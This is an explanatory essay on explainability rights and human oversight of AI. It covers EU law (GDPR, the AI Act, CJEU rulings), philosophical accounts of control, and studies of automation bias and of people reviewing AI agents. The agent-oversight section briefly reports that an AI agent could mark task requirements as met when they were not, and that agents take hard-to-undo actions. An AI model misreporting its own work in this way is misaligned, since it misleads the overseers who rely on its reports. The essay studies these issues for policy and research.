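Buijsman accepts that current explanation methods do little to help people use AI well. He proposes giving opaque AI a different role, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the system. In one arrangement, a health insurer's software automatically pays the claims it scores highly. All other claims go to employees, who decide without help from the software and can give their own reasons for each refusal. In another, software suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.

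This is probably the most practical answer to the dispute, and it fits Robbins's view that decisions, not machines, require explanations. But it leaves some of the software's effects unexplained. If the insurer's software sent more claims from one group to the slower manual queue, every employee could give an honest reason for every refusal without mentioning the queue.

### Knowing a rule and justifying it

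Even a complete and accurate description of a model may not satisfy someone who wants to contest its result. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish models that people cannot understand from models whose rules make no intuitive sense. Explanation methods address only the first problem.

Suppose the bank finds that people who apply before noon are more likely to repay, and openly gives them an extra point. Anyone can understand the rule, and the pattern may be real. An applicant who missed a loan by one point because she works mornings would still ask why the time of day should matter. The bank could answer only by defending its choice to use any pattern that predicts repayment.

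Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. For the loan formula, developers should also document why the threshold is 6. Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion from employers' use of credit scores. Even if a rejected job applicant learns that her score counted against her, she will probably not know that the employer treated it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the evidence for doing so is weak.

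The developer writes the documentation, so it has the same weakness that Busuioc and colleagues find in all communication by the organisation under scrutiny. A plausible explanation of a correlation also does not justify using it. The bank might say, perhaps correctly, that early applicants are better organised, but this would not show that it is fair to lend on that basis.

### The dispute over European data protection law

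The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation that controls their personal data whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. This right covers at least decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects.

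Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The article does not use that phrase. The preamble (recital 71) mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", but preambles do not create binding duties on their own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2016 that people had a right only to general information about how a system works. Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that the article therefore created a right to explanation in substance. Others, according to Nannini and colleagues, warned of an "illusion of remedy", because the law did not specify what kind of explanation would be sufficient.

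In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the legal question in favour of the broader reading. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

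The company did give CK a score, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But that score showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. When the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, CK went to another court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

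The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively exercise their GDPR right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. However complex the system, the company must concisely and intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it *actually* applied, and show the person which of her personal data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

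The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This only partly fits the Court's reasoning, which treats the right mainly as a means of contesting decisions, because a counterfactual is usually more helpful for planning than for contesting a decision. It could still reveal grounds for a challenge. If the bank had to tell the resident of the penalised district that a different address would have got her the loan, she would have a strong case.

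She would also need a way to know whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had worried that companies could provide false information. The Court of Justice requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it arrived at the assessment that led to the refusal, if that assessment differed from the score it gave CK. But it does not give her a general right to see other people's scores to check the explanation herself.

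The ruling takes a similar approach to trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a business secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. CK may still receive only part of the information and have to trust a judge's assessment of the rest.

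### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | At least those that software makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with similar effects, and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
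| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the personal data | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limits | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data case by case | No right for systems in critical infrastructure, where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the right |

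If a caseworker refuses housing benefit after considering a software score, the GDPR right may not apply, because a person was involved. Article 86 would cover the refusal. The deployer, here the city, made the decision and should know its reasons.

The content of the right is more limited, however. An explanation of "the role of the AI system" could be little more than a statement that the score was one of several factors. The city may be unable to say more, because the Act does not clearly require providers to build systems that can explain individual outputs. The exception for other law is also broad. A legislator could use it to exempt fraud detection, where claimants may most want an explanation. Article 86 will probably have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

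### One case at a time

Under both laws, the affected person has to know that software played a part, ask for an explanation, understand the answer and decide whether to challenge it. CK had to fight over a €10 phone contract for more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in her favour, and the case then went back to Vienna. Most people would have given up and found another phone company. People refused housing benefit often have less time and money than CK needed, and nowhere else to apply.

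Critics also object that individual explanations can hide what is wrong with a system. Each refusal letter in the penalised district can look reasonable, and the problem appears only when someone compares many cases. Vredenburgh points out that American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns for this reason. When an employer's hiring shows a worrying pattern, the employer has to justify the practice, and rejected applicants do not have to prove what the employer was thinking.

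People sometimes need an explanation of the general method more than an explanation of their own case. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she was out of work and correctly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could recognise and correct mistaken debts without knowing how the program had handled their own files.

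Defenders of individual rights reply that collective challenges start with individual cases. Vredenburgh's free experts would act as "collecting points". If many people like Kyle Behm took their rejections to the same adviser, she could spot a pattern that none of them could see alone, and explain it to them. The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. CK's claim began with a phone contract, but courts throughout the EU must now follow the interpretation it produced, and companies in Austria have lost a general defence of secrecy.

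This reply is convincing where someone pays for the advisers and keeps their cases together. Even then, an adviser who sees only complaints has a biased sample, because people who got their loans have no reason to visit her. To show that the bank treats one district worse, she would need its records of approved applicants, and neither Article 15(1)(h) nor Article 86 gives her access to them.

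## How human oversight is defined

Human oversight means having people watch an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. It is meant to catch errors earlier than explanations can, because people usually receive an explanation after a decision has affected them. Some definitions require only that a person can intervene at some point, while the most demanding one judges oversight by whether it reduces harm.

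*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious areas and estimates how likely a bleed is. A radiologist reviews the results and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the software's performance is changing over time. If they miss a bleed, the patient may go without urgent treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

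### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines list three forms of oversight:

- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human on the loop: a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation.
- Human in command: a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

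In the hospital, the radiologist who confirms each result is in the loop. The safety officer who tracks monthly error rates is on the loop, and the managers who decide whether to use the software at all are in command.

Human-in-the-loop oversight, which seems the strictest form, means that a person can intervene in every decision. According to the guidelines, this is often neither possible nor desirable. A radiologist can look at every scan, but a bank could not have someone approve every card payment that its fraud software checks.

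The in-command form gives people the widest choice. They can decide not to use a system in a particular situation, set how much discretion staff keep, or ensure that staff can override a result. But the guidelines do not specify what a person in command must know, so a manager who has never seen the system make a mistake could fill the role.

The guidelines do not require any particular form of human oversight. They call for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. This is sensible for fast systems, but it means two hospitals could both claim to have human oversight even if one checks every scan and the other reads a quarterly report.

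### UNESCO and the final decision

UNESCO's Recommendation (2021) calls its principle "human oversight and determination", where "determination" concerns who decides. People may hand over control to AI in limited contexts because it works better, but the choice to do so remains theirs. States should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company, is always legally and ethically responsible for each stage of an AI system's life.

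The Recommendation also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A separate passage calls for "final human determination" in these cases and wherever the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. That could include a refusal of housing benefit that costs someone her home. A radiologist would have to make the final diagnosis even if the software were more accurate.

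UNESCO says much less about the quality of the final human decision. For example, a radiologist who approves every result within two seconds has still formally made the decision. But UNESCO takes an unusually broad view of who can oversee AI, including "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. It also says people should be able to make submissions to a staff member who can review and correct a decision about them.

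### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

EU data protection law attaches legal consequences to the absence of a human. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if

- it is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it, or
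- the person explicitly consents.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", the article, like the GDPR right to an explanation, may not apply if a caseworker took part in the decision. Read literally, it would let a city avoid these duties by having someone click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidance revised in 2018. Under their guidance, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

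In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain its assessment, it gave her a score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only lenders made decisions.

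The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. The Court reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain an automated decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

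Under the ruling, what determines the result matters more than the formal division of labour, so merely adding a person at the end of the process may not be enough. But the Court did not say how much a decision-maker must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A caseworker who agrees with a score in 95% of cases may be following it blindly, or may have checked each file and found that the score was usually right.

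In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a package of amendments separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a second Council draft in April kept the article as a prohibition with limited exemptions. It clarified in the preamble that an automated decision could fall under the contract exemption, as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. A bank could therefore use the exemption more easily, but the applicant would keep the right to human intervention.

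None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the two can only start after that.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly about whether a person took part in a decision. The AI Act's high-risk rules, now postponed, also cover what that person must be able to do.

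The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee (paragraph 2). If CT software works only on adults, for example, its supplier should probably expect that some hospital will use it on a child.

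Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The CT supplier might add a warning for poor-quality images and tell hospitals to have a second radiologist reread a sample of scans.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

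| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | How it might apply in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the software often misses small bleeds, and notice if it starts to miss more |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Keep in mind that a low score does not rule out a bleed |
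| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70% is a probability and not the size of the bleed |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Diagnose a bleed despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halt the software without losing the scans waiting in the queue |

The list is more specific than anything in the guidelines or UNESCO's Recommendation, but it describes abilities rather than results. If a radiologist could override the software but never did, that would not show that the supplier had broken the rule. Clause (b) is the weakest because being aware of a bias does not necessarily prevent it.

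Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as using software to pick out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, one of the two can be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. This is a large exception because mistaken identity can do some of its worst damage in these fields.

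The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

"Support" presumably includes time, but the article sets no minimum. Suppose the supplier instructs radiologists to inspect every highlighted area, and the hospital allows them one minute per scan. The supplier has identified a reasonable measure, and the hospital has assigned a qualified person to carry it out. An authority could argue that a minute is not adequate support, but it would need a way to determine how much time is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI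 Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the hospital has assigned a trained radiologist, but it would take an experiment to find out how much time she needs per scan.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have instead asked when people control a system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons, although governments never agreed on what it meant.

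Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical basis in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons for and against acting, and if that process is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these ideas into two conditions for controlling a machine:

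- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: its results can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The hospital staff's main reason for using the software is to treat dangerous bleeds quickly. Suppose the software has learned that scans from the emergency department's machine are more likely to show a bleed, and raises the score of every scan from that machine. It might do well in tests at this hospital, but it would fail the tracking condition because it would be responding to the wrong fact, namely which machine took the scan.

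Tracing fails if nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for its effects. The engineers may know how the software fails but not that a hospital uses it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The radiologist feels responsible for her patients but may not know about the failures.

This account separates meaningful human control from being in the loop. A system could be under meaningful human control while running unsupervised, if its designers have made it respond to the right reasons and someone knowingly takes responsibility for it. A radiologist with an override button may lack meaningful control if she cannot tell when to press it.

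It is difficult to decide whose reasons are relevant. Doctors may want to avoid missed bleeds, while managers want shorter queues, and a system cannot always serve both. A fraud detection system could follow a benefits agency's reasons perfectly and still treat claimants unjustly, so the tracking condition needs a separate moral judgement about which reasons count. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. They also cite critics who consider it too unclear to use directly in law or policy.

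### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turned from the system to the person overseeing it. They start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an effective overseer needs four things. The radiologist could fail to meet any of them:

- Causal power: she must be able to change what the system does or the effects it has. She lacks this power if the software moves patients with low scores to the back of the queue and she cannot move them forward.
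- Epistemic access: she must be able to know the relevant facts of the situation. A score alone is not enough. She also needs the images, the patient's symptoms and some knowledge of where the software tends to fail.
- Self-control: she must be able to act on her own judgement. At the end of a long night shift, she may suspect that a score is wrong but be too exhausted to pursue it.
- Fitting intentions: her aims must suit the role. If she mainly wants to clear the queue before she goes home, she may approve results that she has the power, knowledge and energy to question.

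Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This definition is useful for assigning blame, because a hospital that gives a radiologist no real power over the software cannot hold her responsible for its mistakes.

The AI Act covers these conditions unevenly. Clauses (a) and (c) of Article 14 cover knowledge, and (d) and (e) cover power. The Act addresses self-control only indirectly, through the clause on automation bias and the deployer's duty to provide support. It does not mention the overseer's intentions. Legislators can hardly require good intentions, but they could look at incentives. For example, a hospital that pays radiologists per scan gives them a reason to agree with the software.

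A radiologist who meets all four conditions may still not make patients safer. Some bleeds are too faint for anyone to see, and even a careful expert can overrule a correct result.

### Oversight judged by reduced harm

Gaube and colleagues include the result of oversight in their definition. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their paper came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre for computer science, and its 20 authors include two of Sterz's co-authors.

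An invented example shows how the Dagstuhl definition differs from the AI Act. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the software misses 10. A radiologist catches 6 of those 10 but overrules the software on 8 patients whose bleeds it had flagged. The hospital now misses 4 + 8 = 12 bleeds instead of 10. She has understood, interpreted and overridden the software, as Article 14 intends, but by the Dagstuhl definition her oversight has failed, at least on missed bleeds.

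The paper describes three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must spot wrong results and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person must overrule bad results and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The radiologist in the example detects errors but does not achieve synergy.

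Oversight also does not have to happen while a patient is waiting. The paper separates at least three layers.

| Layer | What people do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop individual outputs before they cause harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient |
| Systemic | Follow results over many cases and change the system or the way staff use it | A designer notices that the software's performance has drifted and retrains it |
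| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining |

Some problems are visible only in the systemic layer. If the software misses more bleeds in older patients, a radiologist who sees a few such patients a week may never notice, but someone who compares results over a year could. People in different layers can also take different actions. In the paper's example, the radiologist can override one result, a governance committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions where it fails.

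One person can hold more than one of these roles, so a radiologist can use the software and oversee it at the same time. This is realistic, but it means she partly judges her own work, which is a good reason to have the other layers.

The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it in four fields. In a hiring example, they wrote down everyone's duties and found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule has the same weakness, although its requirement for separate verification should help.

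Whether oversight reduces harm is a better test than whether a person is present, but it is hard to apply because the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without oversight. It can do this for missed bleeds by comparing the software's first result with the final diagnosis and the patient's later condition. It may have nothing to count when the harm is to dignity or privacy. The definition also does not specify who decides when risk reduction is "sufficient". Gaube and colleagues accept that compliance is difficult to test, and that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of many interacting AI agents. Developers may need to build limits into those systems before anyone uses them.

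### Who can object, and who can end the programme

Most of these definitions describe people who work for the provider or deployer. The definitions differ in what they offer the patient or claimant and in who can stop using the system.

| Definition | Role of the affected person | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | None in the three forms | Whoever is in command can decide not to use the system |
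| UNESCO | Can make submissions to someone able to correct the decision | People keep the choice of whether to cede control |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Can, in some cases, obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision | The article prohibits some automated decisions, but names nobody to end a programme |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Deployers must tell her about the system if it helps decide about her in fields such as public benefits | Overseers can halt the system, and deployers must suspend it if they suspect a risk |
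| Meaningful human control | None specified | None specified |
| Sterz and colleagues | None specified | Part of the overseer's causal power, if her role includes it |
| Gaube and colleagues | Her reports can inform oversight | Depends on the layer |

Affected people often know things that overseers do not. A claimant can immediately spot a wrong rent figure in the software's records, but a caseworker who sees only a score cannot. The GDPR lets her point out the error, but only after the decision and only in her own case. The Dagstuhl template calls for a description of the people a system affects and suggests using the template in participatory workshops, but it does not give those people a vote.

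Stopping a system once is also different from ending its use. A radiologist can halt the CT software at night, and the hospital can switch it on again in the morning. In the Australian program that averaged people's annual incomes, a caseworker who cancelled one false debt would have left the method in place for everyone else.

Of the four official texts, the EU guidelines deal with this most directly, because they let someone in command weigh a system's wider effects and decide not to use it. But that person usually works for the organisation that bought the system, and may be reluctant to admit the purchase was a mistake. The public oversight in UNESCO's Recommendation could involve a body with less stake in the purchase, such as a parliamentary committee, but the Recommendation gives no particular body the power to end a programme.

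## Whether human overseers can do what the definitions ask

The radiologist who turned 10 missed bleeds into 12 was an invented example, but any reviewer can add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a city's benefit software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A caseworker reviews every case and corrects 40% of the errors, or 20. She also overrides 4% of the 950 correct results, which creates 38 new errors. The city now gets 30 + 38 = 68 cases wrong instead of 50.

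In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × detection rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate

In the city's case, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. To do more good than harm, the caseworker would have to override fewer than about 2.1% of the correct results. This limit falls as the software improves. If the software got only 10 cases in 1,000 wrong and she still caught 40% of the errors, the limit would be 0.4%.

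The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly refusing housing benefit can cause a family to lose its home, while wrongly paying it costs the city some money. The caseworker's review would still be worthwhile if each error she corrected did more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one she added.

People can fail this test by accepting a machine's output too readily (automation bias), which lowers the detection rate, or by being reluctant to follow it even when it is right (algorithm aversion), which raises the false override rate. Training that only makes caseworkers more suspicious could therefore reduce automation bias and still leave the city with more errors.

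### People and AI against either alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most tested conventional AI, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that people and AI together did worse than the comparison.

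| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI tested | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This matters for oversight because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

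The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

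This is a problem for oversight rules, since organisations often buy AI because it outperforms their staff. Whether the evidence counts against oversight depends on what the city would otherwise do. Giving good software to caseworkers who currently decide alone will probably improve their decisions, but adding a caseworker where the software already decides alone may make the decisions worse.

The experiments behind these averages also differed widely, and most measured performance on tasks chosen by researchers. The averages are therefore little evidence of whether a claimant felt that someone had listened to her. The 2026 comparison with the better performer rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses reach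 the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Legislators also want overseers to protect fundamental rights, which accuracy tests do not measure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

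The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals chose alone, and others received advice from one of two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither. Both were random forests, which combine many decision trees and are far simpler than today's language models. The advice included a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics.

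The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who chose without AI slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

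Even when an AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants' scepticism led them to reject a lot of good advice but did not protect women or Italians from discrimination.

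The payment scheme may explain part of the result, because it rewarded performance rather than fairness, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two. But employers and banks also reward performance. In interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the researchers found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, but doesn't say when they should.

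### Automation bias and the limits of explanations

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews the older research on automation bias, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Experts show the bias too. Training reduces it but does not eliminate it, and it persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output.

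London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations from risk assessment tools to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Oversight sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Staff overrode many of its errors, perhaps because they had information about the families that the tool lacked. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine add that drivers have successfully taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and that millions of people have spotted false statements by chatbots.

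The usual remedy is to give the reviewer an explanation, but the experimental results are discouraging. In several studies Green reviews, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. In one, this happened even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that, in their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

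The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, but the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. This may be because generative AI gives more useful explanations, but an explanation can also raise performance simply by persuading people to follow a good system more often. That would improve average performance without helping anyone catch the system's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 result as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

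A more promising approach is to have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the final decision. But the caseworker then does most of the work the city bought the software to save.

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the city using the system decides how quickly caseworkers must process claims.

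### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent may take many steps, such as searching websites or editing files, without asking anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only the finished output does not reliably catch an agent's errors, some of which are hard or impossible to undo. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance either. The paper concludes that agents need human supervision while they work.

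In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people oversee a coding agent. In a laboratory, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in two. The researchers planted the defects, so the results reflect the reviewers more than any particular AI model. They told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

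Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They usually did not realise they had missed one. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures for which they gave a rating. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it.

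A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, reliable agents will be especially difficult to oversee. A third of the tasks in this experiment had a visible failure, and everyday work with a good agent would have far fewer.

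*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display designed to help people review an AI agent's work. The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agents browse the web, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The original display listed everything the agent had done. The new one also showed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each of them, and what it had assumed. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers were right.

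Their accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a group this size. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks beside the requirements contributed, since the agent could mark a requirement as met when it was not.

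The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new. If reviewers catch 54% of wrong answers and reject 8% of correct ones, as they did with the old display, review reduces errors only when the agent is wrong more than about 13% of the time. Two rejections are too few to make this estimate reliable, and someone who rejects a correct answer may just check it again. But half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who reduce errors at that rate may add errors when an agent is nearly always right.

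*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so researchers know little about how people supervise AI in their own work. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they put less effort into checking when little was at stake. This choice is often sensible, but a laboratory test that counts every missed error as a failure cannot distinguish it from carelessness.

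### False security and misplaced blame

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect, and that better training alone would not solve the problem. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and governments adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.

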